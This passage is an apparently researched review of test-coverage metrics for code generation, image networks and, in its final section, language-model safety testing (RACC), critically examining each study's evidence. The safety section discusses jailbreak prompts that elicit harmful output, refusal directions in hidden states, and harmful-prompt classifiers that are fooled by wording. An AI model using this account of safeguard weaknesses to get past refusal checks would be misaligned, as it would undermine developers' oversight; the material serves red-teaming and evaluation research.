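1. Average the integers from n through m.
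2. Round the result and convert it to binary.
3. Return −1 if n is greater than m.

If the model omits the third requirement, tests with the inputs (1, 5) and (7, 13) still run every statement and pass. A test with (7, 5) exposes the fault without raising statement coverage, as the RETRY test did for the file-saving program in the first section. It does raise prompt coverage, from 2/3 to 3/3.

Deciding which test covers which requirement is harder, since a test is code and a requirement is a sentence. Tambon and colleagues use a language model's attention, the mechanism that determines how much each part of the text influences the processing of the rest. Their method works as follows:

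1. A parser splits the description into requirements.
2. A language model reads the description and one test, and estimates the probability that the test follows from the description. Its surprise is the negative logarithm of that probability.
3. The software boosts the model's attention to one requirement and measures the surprise again.
4. If the surprise falls by more than a set amount, the test covers that requirement.
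5. The software repeats this for the other tests and uncovered requirements, then divides the number covered by the total.

With invented numbers, the results for the test with inputs (7, 5) might look like this:

| | Probability | Surprise | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No boost | 0.60 | 0.51 | |
| Requirement 1 boosted | 0.55 | 0.60 | +0.09 |
| Requirement 3 boosted | 0.75 | 0.29 | −0.22 |

If the surprise must fall by more than 0.05, the test covers requirement 3 but not requirement 1.

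The software boosts the requirement's share of the attention toward a target of 10 percent. If the share is 4 percent, the software multiplies it by 2.5 and rescales all the shares to add up to 100 percent, which leaves the requirement with about 9 percent. If the share is already 10 percent, there is no boost. The model calculates attention at many points, so a requirement it already uses heavily may get little boost overall and wrongly appear uncovered.

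Boosting also adds noise, so Tambon and colleagues chose how far surprise had to fall by trying values on a small set of examples. They tested whether the resulting scores were related to code coverage and fault detection, but did not compare individual coverage decisions with human judgements in these experiments.

The study used 164 Python problems from HumanEval+ and 112 programming contest tasks from LiveCodeBench. A language model wrote ten solutions to each. The study measured coverage with two small open models, Qwen2.5-Coder and Gemma3. Test suites with higher prompt coverage were more likely to detect faults, even after a statistical adjustment for suite size. For suites of three tests on HumanEval+, going from no coverage to full coverage raised the estimated chance of detection by 39 percentage points with Qwen and 15 with Gemma. On LiveCodeBench, the increases were 7 and 9 points,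 respectively. On both benchmarks, the effect shrank as suites grew.

In another experiment, GPT-4.1-nano wrote extra tests for faulty programs whose faults the initial tests had missed. In one version it saw the faulty code with the unexecuted lines marked, and in the other it saw the description with the uncovered requirements marked. A test triggers a fault if the faulty and correct programs behave differently on it. It detects the fault if it also fails the faulty program and passes the correct one:

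| Benchmark | Guided by | Faults triggered | Faults detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ (88 faults) | code coverage | 54 (61.4%) | 16 (18.2%) |
| HumanEval+ (88 faults) | prompt coverage | 81 (92.0%) | 43 (48.9%) |
| LiveCodeBench (68 faults) | code coverage | 35 (51.5%) | 16 (23.5%) |
| LiveCodeBench (68 faults) | prompt coverage | 52 (76.5%) | 39 (57.4%) |

Prompt coverage did much better, but the comparison is biased in its favor. Zhao and colleagues found that a model that reads faulty code may copy the mistake into the answer its test expects. *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation* (2024) reports that 73.9 percent of tests were accurate when models saw a description with correct code, compared with 47.1 percent when the code was incorrect.

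The table shows the same problem. On HumanEval+, the tests guided by code detected 30 percent of the faults they triggered, compared with 53 percent for those guided by the description. If both had detected 53 percent, the code-guided tests would have found about 29 faults instead of 16, closing nearly half of the gap. The rest of the gap may not be due to coverage either. No model received the description without any requirements marked, so reading the description may have been enough to write better tests.

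Prompt coverage also depends on the description being complete. Tambon and colleagues imagine a booking system with cancellations, refunds and email notifications. If its description doesn't mention double bookings, a test suite can reach 100 percent without testing them. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) report in *What Prompts Don't Say* that such gaps are common. They studied 60 plausible requirements for three tasks, including travel advice, where a prompt might not ask for a reminder about visas. Models reliably met unstated requirements in 41.1 percent of cases. But when developers switched to a newer model, large drops in performance were almost twice as common for unstated requirements as for stated ones. The requirements missing from the list may therefore most need regular testing.

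### Who writes the list and who checks it

| Method | Who writes the list | What matches tests to it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheckList | researchers, with additions from testers | the tester's judgement | capabilities that none of them thought of |
| EvalTree | a language model, from the test items | the clustering that builds the tree | anything the suite does not test |
| Prompt Coverage Adequacy | whoever describes the task | changes in a language model's surprise | requirements that the description omits |

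None of the three checks that its list is complete. CheckList leaves this to the testers, EvalTree guarantees only that the tree includes every item in the suite, and Prompt Coverage Adequacy takes the description as given.

One way to check a list is to compare it with another that someone compiled independently. *Beyond Testers' Biases* did this for Weaver on four topics and found that its generated lists contained 90.6 percent of the concepts that people had identified without it. For pedestrian detection, the figure was 91.8 percent. The missing concepts were either very specific or combinations, such as the use of fossil fuels in developing countries, whose parts usually appeared on the list separately. This kind of comparison cannot find concepts that are missing from both lists.

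## Image features learned by generative models

The lists in the previous two sections were made of words, which came from engineers, a task description or a language model. Whoever describes images in words may leave out something that affects the network, so some researchers have tried to get the list from the images themselves. They train a second model on the network's training images and use the main ways in which those images differ as coverage units. The tester doesn't need to look inside the network under test.

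### Variational autoencoders

The second model is usually a variational autoencoder (VAE), which consists of two networks. The encoder compresses an image to a short list of numbers, and the decoder rebuilds the image from them. Each position in the list is a latent dimension. Training raises this total:

```
accuracy of the rebuilt image − β × distance between the latent numbers and a bell curve
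```

The first term forces the few numbers to carry the most important information about the image. The second keeps each latent dimension close to a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so testers have a known scale to divide into ranges. Raising β above 1 also encourages the dimensions to vary independently, so each is more likely to have one meaning.

This can work well on dSprites, a collection of simple drawings. Each image has 4,096 pixels (64 by 64), but a program drew all the images from just five factors: shape (square, ellipse or heart), size, rotation, horizontal position and vertical position. In *Input Distribution Coverage*, Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2023) trained a VAE with six latent dimensions on these drawings. When they changed one latent dimension at a time and ran the decoder, five of the dimensions appeared to match the five factors, while changing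 the sixth had no effect on the image. They call the sixth a noise dimension and leave it out of the coverage calculation.

### How Input Distribution Coverage works

Their metric, Input Distribution Coverage (IDC), has five steps:

1. Train a VAE on the same images as the network under test, and drop any noise dimensions.
2. Discard test images that don't resemble the training images. One filter briefly retrains the encoder on the test image alone. If this greatly improves the model's fit to the image, the image is probably invalid.
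3. Encode the remaining images. Discard any whose latent numbers, taken together, are unusually close to zero or far from it.
4. Divide each dimension into ranges that each hold an equal share of the bell curve.
5. Calculate t-way coverage, with the dimensions as attributes and the ranges as their values. Combinations that lie entirely in the region excluded by step 3 don't count.

Suppose a VAE has three useful dimensions, which stand for horizontal position, vertical position and size, and the tester divides each into four ranges. A quarter of a standard bell curve lies below −0.67, a quarter between −0.67 and 0, a quarter between 0 and 0.67, and a quarter above 0.67. The suite has four images, one of them completely black. The filter discards the black image, and the encoder gives these numbers for the others:

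| Image | Horizontal | Vertical | Size | Ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1, 3, 4 |
| 2 | −0.9 | 0.5 | −0.2 | 1, 3, 2 |
| 3 | 0.4 | −1.0 | 1.5 | 3, 1, 4 |

The coverage depends on how many dimensions the tester combines:

| Coverage unit | Total | Covered |
|---|---|---|
| Single range | 3 × 4 = 12 | 6 (50%) |
| Pair of ranges | 3 × 4² = 48 | 8 (17%) |
| Triple of ranges | 4³ = 64 | 3 (5%) |

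Three images could cover nine pairs, but images 1 and 2 share a horizontal and a vertical range, so they cover one pair twice.

The tester can also see which ranges no image covers, such as range 4 of the horizontal value. The tester can then pick a number from that range and run the decoder to produce a picture of the missing case. In an example with five dimensions of four ranges each, Dola and colleagues found that three valid images covered 11 of the 20 single ranges, or 55 percent. Two generated images covered the other nine.

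### Does the score track diversity?

Because the factors behind dSprites images are known, Dola and colleagues could check whether IDC rises with new kinds of images or just with more images. They divided each latent dimension into ten ranges and measured coverage of combinations of ranges from three dimensions. With shapes of two sizes, median coverage was 60.6 percent. Adding about 12,000 images of a third size raised it to 70.9 percent, while adding about 221,000 more images of the first two sizes raised it only to 63.2 percent. The new kind of image raised coverage more in 585 of 750 such comparisons.

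Rotation was the exception. A square turned by 90 degrees looks the same, so many of the "new" rotations produced no new images, and the VAE can only learn differences that are visible in the pixels.

Another experiment compared IDC with mutation testing, using mutants of a network that classifies handwritten digits. A suite of left-leaning digits and the full test set both had mutation scores of 100 percent, but IDC coverage was only 36 percent for the suite, compared with 59 percent for the full set. IDC coverage therefore showed a gap that the mutation score did not, although part of the difference must come from the suite's smaller size.

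Dola and colleagues also compared IDC with six metrics based on the network's neurons. They started with the standard test sets for digits, clothing and small photographs, and added images from nine test generators, 1,000 at a time. A good metric, they argue, should rise noticeably when a suite gains a new type of image. After they left out two cases in which the filter had rejected most of the images, 25 remained:

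| Metric | Cases in which coverage rose by less than 1% |
|---|---|
| Input Distribution Coverage | 5 of 25 |
| Surprise coverage (distance version) | 8 of 25 |
| Upper-boundary coverage | 19 of 25 |

IDC was significantly more sensitive than the four metrics not in the table, including basic neuron coverage, but its advantage over the two in the table was not statistically significant. The settings also favored IDC. Dola and colleagues chose 20 ranges per dimension so that the original test sets would cover no more than 80 percent of the triples, which left room for the score to rise. A rise in coverage also doesn't show that the added images are useful tests.

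The filter accounted for over 99 percent of the method's running time. Filtering 10,000 images of digits took more than two hours, while the other steps took seconds. A faster filter cut the total time for small photographs from about three hours to 15 minutes.

### Does the score track failures?

Dola and colleagues tested whether IDC predicts failures by building 20 suites for each latent dimension. The first suite held every image in the first range, and each later suite added every image in the next range. The rank correlation between coverage and the number of misclassified images was between 0.99 and 1 on data sets that included ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

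This correlation is much weaker evidence than it looks. Each suite contains all the images of the one before, so neither coverage nor the number of errors can fall. Counting the images would have given almost the same correlation. The experiment does show that the networks' errors were spread across the ranges, so a suite confined to a few ranges would have missed some of them.

*TEASMA* (Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and colleagues, 2023) independently tested IDC on seven image networks. Because one fault can cause many errors, the study counted each cluster of similar misclassified images as one fault. A test suite detected a fault if it contained at least one image from that cluster. Across random suites of different sizes, the rank correlation between IDC and the share of faults detected was at least 0.99, but suite size could again explain most of this correlation.

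They then asked a more practical question: can a tester convert a coverage score into an estimate of the share of faults detected? They fitted a curve for each network on its training images and used it to predict the result for suites drawn from the test images:

| Metric | Typical prediction error |
|---|---|
| Mutation score | 9 percentage points |
| Surprise coverage (distance version) | 17 points |
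| Input Distribution Coverage | 18 points |

The curves differed widely between networks, so the same IDC score can correspond to very different shares of faults. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues suggest that IDC predicts less well because its list doesn't depend on the network under test, so images that the network handles correctly raise coverage too. However, the procedure ran about eight times faster with IDC than with mutation testing.

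### Manifold combination coverage

A fairer test of such metrics holds suite size fixed and compares the results with random selection. Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl, in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, did this for manifold combination coverage, an earlier metric of the same kind. A manifold, in this context, is the small region of all possible pixel patterns that contains realistic images. The metric divides each of d latent dimensions into k ranges and counts full combinations:

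```
                                 combinations that contain at least one test
manifold combination coverage =  -------------------------------------------
                                 k^d
```

In one example with two dimensions, each divided into ten ranges, Byun and colleagues left all 2s and 6s out of a test suite of handwritten digits. When they decoded the combinations of ranges that the suite missed, some of the pictures were 2s and 6s.

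The number of full combinations becomes unmanageable as dimensions are added. Byun and colleagues used seven dimensions with five or six ranges each, which gives 78,125 or 279,936 combinations. For some of the models that Dola and colleagues used, the number would be around 10^81, which is why IDC counts triples. The older metric also has no filter for invalid images.

Byun and colleagues tested nine networks, three for each of three tasks: reading digits, classifying small photographs and steering a car. For each metric they went through a large pool of images in random order and kept an image only if it covered something new, up to a fixed maximum. They also tried a method that doesn't use coverage at all, which picks the images that the network is least certain about. The table gives the share of selected images on which the network failed:

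| Task | Random | Manifold coverage | Surprise coverage | Least certain first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 11–12% | 7–8% | 15–27% | 31–41% |
| Small photographs | 11% | 11–12% | 11–18% | 25–43% |
| Steering | 16–17% | 31–65% | not reported | 56–78% |

(For one photograph network the paper prints a random rate of 0.011, apparently a misprint for 0.11, and the table leaves it out.)

Manifold coverage was worse than random selection for digits, no better for photographs and much better for steering. The steering pool came from different driving conditions than the training data, and Byun and colleagues point out that metrics favoring novelty did well on it. Such metrics may therefore be most useful when a system moves to a new environment.

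Picking the images each network was least certain about beat manifold coverage on every network, and combining the two methods found fewer failures than uncertainty alone. But uncertainty can't replace coverage entirely, because it requires a pool with more images than the team can afford to label, doesn't measure how thorough an existing suite is, and tends to distort the mix of images. Manifold coverage did better at preserving the mix. For steering, its suites scored 0.76 to 0.81 on how closely they matched the distribution of steering angles in the training data, where 1 is a perfect match, while random suites scored 0.64.

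Many failures can come from only a few faults. As an indirect check, Byun and colleagues retrained each network on the selected images, reasoning that a suite exposing more gaps in the training data should improve the network more. On average, manifold coverage did slightly worse on this check than the neuron-based metrics, so there is little evidence that it finds more distinct faults.

### Weighting features inside the network

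IDC and manifold coverage treat every dimension as equally important, even if the network ignores it. Alshareef, Berthier and colleagues (2023), in *Weight-based Semantic Testing Approach for Deep Neural Networks*, give up independence from the network to avoid this. They compress the activations of a few chosen layers into a handful of features per layer and divide each feature into intervals. Then they build a simplified statistical model of how the features in one layer depend on those in the layer before. To find a feature's weight, they disturb it and measure how much the model's probabilities change. The weights add up to 1, and coverage is:

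```
weighted coverage = sum over features of (weight × share of the feature's intervals exercised)
```

Suppose two features have five intervals each and weights of 0.7 and 0.3. A suite that exercises four intervals of the first and two of the second scores 0.7 × 4/5 + 0.3 × 2/5 = 0.68. With equal weights it would score 0.60.

In one run on clothing images, the unweighted metric rose from 0.81 to 0.84 as a generator added tests, and the weighted metric rose from 0.84 to 0.90. The two metrics add up different things, so the higher number doesn't mean better testing, although Alshareef and colleagues treat higher coverage as a sign of success. The weighted search found three adversarial images and the unweighted search found one, which is too few to compare.

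The weights reflect the features the network uses, which may not be the ones it should use. If a driving network has wrongly learned to ignore pedestrians outside crossings, any feature related to those pedestrians will have a low weight, and a test suite can score well without testing it.

### Are latent dimensions concepts?

The latent dimensions learned from dSprites come close to being concepts, but dSprites images have, by design, a few separate factors. Road scenes have far more factors, and those factors overlap.

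Dola and colleagues acknowledge that one dimension may mix several factors and that one factor may be spread over several dimensions. Their clothing models had no dimensions that people could recognize. They argue that the ranges span the whole latent space, so every factor must fall somewhere within them, whether or not anyone can name it. This is a reasonable defense of IDC as a measure of diversity, but full coverage doesn't guarantee that a suite contains a particular concept. Suppose fog corresponds to one combination of ranges in four dimensions. A suite can cover every combination of ranges in three dimensions, and so reach 100 percent, without including a foggy image.

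Conditions missing from the training data are a more serious problem, because the VAE is trained on the same images as the network. If none of them shows a pedestrian outside a crossing, the VAE is unlikely to learn a dimension for that condition. If a tester then adds such a photograph, the encoder may place it among ordinary street scenes, or the filter may discard it as invalid, in which case a valuable test would add nothing to the score.

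The filter is meant to stop unrealistic images from inflating coverage, as they can with neuron metrics. For rare events, Dola and colleagues suggest, as future work, measuring coverage separately in the outer regions of the latent space, where unusual images lie. This could help with conditions that are rare in the training data, but not with those that are absent.

The dimensions can also change when someone trains the VAE again. Dola and colleagues trained each of their dSprites models ten times and found that coverage followed much the same pattern each time. Changing the type of VAE made a larger difference. For small photographs, the number of useful dimensions ranged from 11 to 63, depending on the type. With 20 ranges per dimension, that gives between 1.3 million and 318 million possible triples before any are excluded, so the same test images received different coverage scores.

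Dola and colleagues recommend choosing the VAE whose latent values best fit the assumed normal distribution. Even with this rule, two scores are comparable only if they come from the same trained VAE.

### Attributes with names

More recent work returns to named attributes but has software label the images. *RBT4DNN* (Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues, 2025) starts from requirements written by experts, such as "If a vehicle is within 10 meters, in front and in the same ..." Software labels the training images with the terms in the condition. For road scenes, it first converts each image into a graph of the vehicles, the lanes and the relationships between them. The researchers then adapt an image generator to produce new scenes that meet the condition.

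The second half of the requirement provides an oracle, because any output that accelerates the car is a failure. A latent dimension has no rule for identifying failures. Mozumder and colleagues generate tests without calculating a coverage score, but their labels could serve as the attributes for calculating t-way coverage.

*From Modalities to Propositions* (2026) uses named attributes to measure coverage. It maps each driving scene to a set of short propositions, including 29 categories of what the car is doing, and compares how often they occur in different data sets. The comparison shows which concepts and combinations are missing from the training or test data, so engineers can tell directly what data to request. But the set of propositions may itself be incomplete.

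Labels from a model can also be wrong. *ConceptScope* (2025) tested a simple method in which a vision-language model, which produces text from an image, describes each image in detail. A model is then prompted to check whether the description includes a given attribute. The descriptions captured the general appearance but often missed the specific attribute. The two vision-language models tested, BLIP-2 and LLaVA-NeXT, are small and old by current standards, so newer ones may do better. A tester could also ask the model about each attribute directly.

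False detections are a bigger problem for a coverage score than missed ones. If a model detects fog in only half of all foggy images, a suite with five foggy images still has a 97 percent chance of counting fog as covered, assuming the errors are independent. But if the model wrongly detects fog in one clear image out of a thousand, a suite of 10,000 clear images will produce about ten false detections, and one is enough to mark fog as covered. People should therefore check the images behind any concept that only a few tests appear to contain.

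## Safety directions inside a language model

Developers test a language model's refusals by sending it harmful requests and checking that it declines them. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) introduced RACC (representation-aware coverage criteria, called RACA in an earlier version of their paper) to measure how thoroughly a set of such prompts tests the model. Like neuron coverage, RACC takes its coverage units from inside the model. Its units are directions in the model's hidden states. A direction can combine many neurons, so it can represent a concept that no single neuron does.

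### From calibration prompts to directions

A hidden state is a list of thousands of numbers, so each prompt is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Principal component analysis finds the direction in which the points are most spread out, then the direction at right angles to the first with the most remaining spread, and so on. If the points were people's heights and arm lengths, the first direction would run from small people to large ones, because the two measurements rise together. The second would separate people with long arms for their height from people with short ones.

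RACC applies this to harmful prompts:

1. Collect 100 harmful prompts, called the calibration set, that represent what the model should refuse.
2. Run them through the model and record the hidden states from four middle layers (15 to 18 of 32), where earlier research found rich information about meaning.
3. In each layer, subtract the average of the 100 hidden states and find the 64 directions with the most spread.
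4. Run the test suite through the model and score each prompt on each direction.
5. Calculate coverage from the scores and average it over the four layers.

The score of prompt x on direction j is:

```
f_j(x) = v_j · (h(x) − μ)
```

Here h(x) is the prompt's hidden state, μ is the calibration average and v_j is the direction. The dot means multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding up the products. Suppose hidden states had only two numbers, the average was (4, 4), and the two directions were (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6). A prompt with hidden state (10, 7) differs from the average by (6, 3). Its scores are 0.6 × 6 + 0.8 × 3 = 6 on the first direction and 0.8 × 6 − 0.6 × 3 = 3 on the second.

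Wei and colleagues describe the score as a magnitude, so a score of −6 apparently counts as much as 6. But the two ends of a direction can have different meanings. If prompts about weapons lie at one end and prompts about harassment at the other, a suite with only weapons prompts can cover the direction.

### The six criteria

Safety Feature Coverage is the share of directions on which at least one prompt in the test suite T scores above a threshold ε, normally 5.0:

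```
                           number of directions j with f_j(x) > ε for some prompt x in T
Safety Feature Coverage =  -------------------------------------------------------------
                           number of directions
```

Pairwise Concept Coverage does the same for pairs of directions, with a lower threshold of 2.5. One prompt must pass the threshold on both:

```
                             number of pairs (i, j) with f_i(x) > ε and f_j(x) > ε for some x in T
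Pairwise Concept Coverage =  ---------------------------------------------------------------------
                             number of pairs
```

With 64 directions there are 64 × 63 / 2 = 2,016 pairs. A smaller example has four directions and three prompts:

| Prompt | Direction 1 | Direction 2 | Direction 3 | Direction 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.1 | 3.0 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 2.8 | 0.9 | 5.5 | 0.3 |
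| 3 | 1.0 | 4.2 | 2.7 | 0.8 |

Only directions 1 and 3 exceed 5.0, so Safety Feature Coverage is 2/4. Each prompt exceeds 2.5 on two directions, and together the prompts cover three of the six pairs. Direction 2 belongs to two covered pairs although it isn't covered. This can't happen with the driving lists, where covering a pair of values always covers both values.

The other four criteria are:

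| Criterion | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Top-K Feature Coverage | the share of directions that are among some prompt's two highest scores |
| Feature Intensity Coverage | the share of score ranges that the suite reaches, with ten ranges per direction |
| Semantic Cluster Coverage | the share of 32 clusters of calibration prompts that are the nearest cluster to some test prompt |
| Cluster Boundary Coverage | the share of clusters with a test prompt that is nearest to them but more than 8.0 from their center |

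(For the last one, the paper's formula divides by the number of prompts, but its published values fit division by the number of clusters.)

Top-K Feature Coverage and Semantic Cluster Coverage have no threshold. Every prompt has two highest scores and a nearest cluster, so a harmless prompt, such as a request for a cake recipe, can always count towards both.

### Three design principles and the suites that test them

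Wei and colleagues want the metric to meet three conditions. A reworded version of a prompt already in the suite should add little coverage. A harmless prompt should also add little, since the model has nothing to refuse. A jailbreak, a prompt that gets the model to produce harmful content despite its safety training, should add more than an ordinary harmful prompt.

The third condition is unusual because the general formula for concept coverage counts a test whether or not the system passes it. A jailbreak on a topic that the suite already includes adds no new topic, so a measure of breadth alone would not rise. RACC is therefore meant to measure both how varied the prompts are and how likely they are to reveal a failure.

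To test the conditions, the researchers started with a suite of ordinary harmful prompts and enlarged it in four ways, by adding either more ordinary prompts, paraphrases, harmless prompts, or prompts that had already made the model produce harmful output ("effective prompts"). They also built suites of the original size by replacing some of the ordinary prompts with paraphrases, harmless prompts or effective prompts.

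The harmful prompts came from two benchmarks. SorryBench has more than 400 prompts in 44 categories, and ORBench-Toxic has thousands in 10 categories. The harmless prompts came from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. The three models (Vicuna, Llama 2 and Qwen 2.5) have about 7 billion parameters each and are far less capable than current models.

### How much each kind of prompt adds

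RACC's combined score averages the percentage changes in its six criteria, and the baseline averages those of five neuron metrics. These are the average changes across the three models:

| Prompts added | RACC, SorryBench | Neurons, SorryBench | RACC, ORBench | Neurons, ORBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary harmful | +5.82% | +8.75% | +11.02% | +7.90% |
| Paraphrases | +1.74% | +7.77% | +6.74% | +21.65% |
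| Harmless | +0.76% | +21.56% | +2.68% | +43.26% |
| Effective | +7.67% | +9.60% | +17.89% | +12.89% |

RACC and the neuron baseline differ most clearly on harmless prompts. Adding them raises the baseline more than any other addition does, but barely changes RACC's score. When harmless prompts replaced harmful ones, RACC's score fell by 4.90 percent on SorryBench and 9.57 percent on ORBench, while the baseline rose by 16.76 and 30.35 percent. This agrees with Ren and colleagues' finding that neuron metrics respond mainly to new inputs.

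The baseline is a weak comparison, though. One of its metrics is the number of distinct patterns of highly active neurons. For Qwen on SorryBench, this was evidently just the number of prompts, since it started at 200, rose by exactly 25 percent for every enlarged suite and did not change when prompts were replaced.

The 17.89 and 12.89 percent results for effective prompts are less impressive than they look, because ordinary prompts also raise both scores. On ORBench, effective prompts raised the RACC score by 6.87 percentage points more than ordinary prompts did, and the neuron baseline's score by 4.99 points more. On SorryBench, the differences were only 1.85 and 0.85 points.

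RACC also overcounts paraphrases. On ORBench, they added more than half as much coverage as new harmful prompts did. Under Top-K Feature Coverage, they added slightly more than the new prompts (15.36 percent against 15.19), so this criterion did not discount repetition at all.

RACC can help trim a large set of prompts. Wei and colleagues built a mix of 50 percent ordinary harmful prompts, 40 percent paraphrases and 10 percent harmless prompts, then kept only the prompts that raised coverage by a set amount. With RACC's combined score, ordinary harmful prompts made up 70 percent of those kept on SorryBench and 67 percent on ORBench. With the neuron baseline, they made up 39 and 50 percent, no better than picking at random.

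### How stable are the differences?

The paper reports the same combination of model, benchmark, calibration size and number of directions in three experiments. All three use Vicuna on SorryBench with 100 calibration prompts and 64 directions, but they give quite different changes in RACC's combined score:

| Prompts added | Main experiment | Test of calibration size | Test of number of directions |
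|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary harmful | +7.62% | +5.76% | +7.65% |
| Paraphrases | +1.30% | +2.79% | +6.35% |
| Harmless | +1.00% | +0.22% | +5.01% |
| Effective | +7.63% | +10.20% | +7.94% |

This is probably because each experiment drew different prompts, though the suites may also have differed in size. Harmless prompts added the least in every experiment, so that finding holds up, although in the last one they added about two thirds as much as ordinary prompts. The advantage of effective prompts over ordinary ones ranged from 0.01 to 4.44 points, so the average advantage of 1.85 points on SorryBench is too small to support the third principle. The ORBench result is stronger because the advantage was at least 3.4 points for each of the three models.

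On a larger model, Vicuna with 13 billion parameters, effective prompts added 7.88 percent on SorryBench and ordinary ones added 1.40 percent. But paraphrases added 2.61 percent, more than the new harmful prompts did. Wei and colleagues say they don't know whether the method works on much larger models. It also requires access to hidden states, which companies that sell access to closed models don't usually provide.

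### Thresholds and saturation

A fixed threshold does not suit every model. For Qwen, the original SorryBench suite already scored 0.99 on Safety Feature Coverage and 1.00 on Pairwise Concept Coverage, and the original ORBench suite scored 1.00 on both. Qwen's hidden states probably contain larger numbers than those of the other models, so nearly every direction passes the threshold, and adding tests can barely raise either score.

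Saturation also makes the metric seem less sensitive to harmless prompts than it is, because adding them cannot raise a score that is already 1.00. The effect on the main result is small. Without Qwen, harmless prompts raise the combined score on SorryBench by about 0.8 percent instead of 0.76 percent.

Safety Feature Coverage has another problem on SorryBench. The third principle requires effective prompts to raise coverage more than ordinary ones, but averaged over the three models, coverage rose by 5.01 percent with effective prompts and 5.18 percent with ordinary ones. The results varied by model. Effective prompts raised coverage more than ordinary ones for Llama (9.22 percent against 5.23), but less than half as much for Vicuna (4.59 against 9.51).

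To address concerns about hand-picked settings, Wei and colleagues introduced AdaRACC, a version that calculates the settings from the calibration set. For example, it sets the threshold for Safety Feature Coverage at the 90th percentile of calibration scores, so a model with larger numbers in its hidden states would get a higher threshold. But the tool keeps this threshold between 3.0 and 8.0, and Vicuna already reaches the upper limit on ORBench. The paper's adaptive results are for Vicuna, so they don't show whether the method solves the problem on Qwen.

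They also weaken the case for the third principle. These are the gains with adaptive settings:

| Criterion | SorryBench, ordinary | SorryBench, effective | ORBench, ordinary | ORBench, effective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Feature | +29.2% | +3.6% | +19.8% | 0.0% |
| Top-K Feature | +6.7% | +4.3% | +2.1% | +0.8% |
| Feature Intensity | +4.4% | +0.9% | +5.2% | +1.1% |
| Semantic Cluster | +12.2% | +7.1% | +10.3% | +1.1% |
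| Pairwise Concept | +8.3% | +1.2% | +16.7% | +2.5% |
| Cluster Boundary | +8.7% | +13.3% | +7.9% | +13.8% |

Ordinary prompts added more than effective ones in 10 of the 12 comparisons. The paper nevertheless describes the adaptive results as consistent with the expected trends, and says that for the first three criteria the gain from effective prompts "consistently and substantially exceeds" the others.

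The results are more favorable for suites of equal size. Replacing ordinary prompts with effective ones raised coverage on all six criteria on both benchmarks, and replacing them with harmless prompts lowered it in 11 of 12 cases. With adaptive settings, RACC can therefore still discount harmless prompts, but the evidence that it rewards effective ones is mixed.

### What do the directions represent?

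The analysis produces 64 unnamed directions. If a suite misses direction 37, the tester knows that something is missing but not what test to write next. With the driving lists, the tester also gets a description of what is missing, such as a pedestrian at night.

To show that the directions have meanings, Wei and colleagues looked at the highest-scoring prompts for five of the first ten directions for Vicuna on ORBench. They named these directions deception, workplace harassment, sexual content, weapons and self-harm. The sample prompts fit these themes well. But five directions are too few to establish that all 64 have a clear meaning, and the later ones account for smaller and smaller differences among the calibration prompts.

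Some of the high-scoring prompts are also harmless. The two examples for sexual content ask for explanations of sexual harassment and polyamory. Another question, about how the model protects user data from hackers, adds more to Pairwise Concept Coverage than any other prompt in the suite. It passes the threshold on 24 directions, so it alone covers 276 of the 2,016 pairs (14 percent). Part of the problem is that ORBench includes these questions among its toxic prompts, but the metric does not correct those labels.

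The method gives a reason to expect this. Every calibration prompt is supposed to be harmful, and the method subtracts the prompts' average, including whatever they all share, before looking for directions. The directions therefore describe how harmful prompts differ from each other, and need not separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. The differences may be in topic, but also in length or wording.

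Evidence suggests that wording is prominent in hidden states. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones by their hidden states. The classifiers were over 98 percent accurate on new prompts from the data sets used in training. On harmful prompts from two other data sets, accuracy was never above 44 percent and sometimes close to zero.

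The researchers then replaced the harmful content of prompts with harmless content but kept the sentence structure, so that instructions for making a weapon became instructions for making bread. The classifiers recognized only 8 to 37 percent of these prompts as harmless. After a language model reworded the prompts, they recognized 83 to 100 percent. The classifiers also flagged 40 to 80 percent of harmless questions containing alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process".

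Wang and colleagues' results suggest testing RACC with harmless questions phrased like harmful ones. This would be a harder control than Alpaca, whose everyday instructions differ from harmful requests in wording as well as content. If these questions added as little coverage as the Alpaca prompts did, that would be stronger evidence that RACC measures harm. However, the classifiers Wang and colleagues studied are not the same as RACC's directions, and they did not test coverage.

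Other research supports using several directions. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) calculated a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal and compared them by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Typical values were 0.4 to 0.6, so the kinds of refusal were related but distinct.

Principal component analysis forces every pair of directions to be at right angles, with a cosine similarity of exactly 0. If the directions for two kinds of refusal have a similarity of 0.5, they are 60 degrees apart, so two components at right angles cannot match both. At least one component must mix several concepts or capture only part of one. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* found that adjusting the model along any of the refusal directions it studied produced much the same trade-off between refusing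 harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. Prompts that have different representations inside the model may therefore still test a largely shared refusal mechanism.

### What the calibration set leaves out

The calibration set determines the concept list. If none of the 100 prompts concerns financial fraud, there may be no direction that represents it, and a test suite loses no coverage by omitting fraud prompts. If someone adds a fraud prompt, the method still scores it on the existing directions and assigns it to the nearest cluster. The image metrics have the same weakness.

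A hundred prompts is a small sample for a benchmark with 44 categories. If each category had ten prompts, a random sample of 100 would miss about three categories. Wei and colleagues instead gave priority to prompts that had drawn harmful output. This may leave out categories that the model reliably refuses, which a team would still want to retest after an update. It may also raise the scores of effective prompts, since the calibration set consists of similar ones.

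The number of directions doesn't reveal such gaps, because the tester chooses it. A calibration set containing only weapons prompts could also produce 64 directions, and a suite of varied weapons prompts could then score close to 100 percent.

Wei and colleagues tested how the size of the calibration set affects the results, again with Vicuna on SorryBench:

| Calibration prompts | Ordinary prompts added | Effective prompts added |
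|---|---|---|
| 10 | +1.71% | +0.73% |
| 20 | +3.70% | +4.56% |
| 50 | +6.04% | +8.31% |
| 100 | +5.76% | +10.20% |

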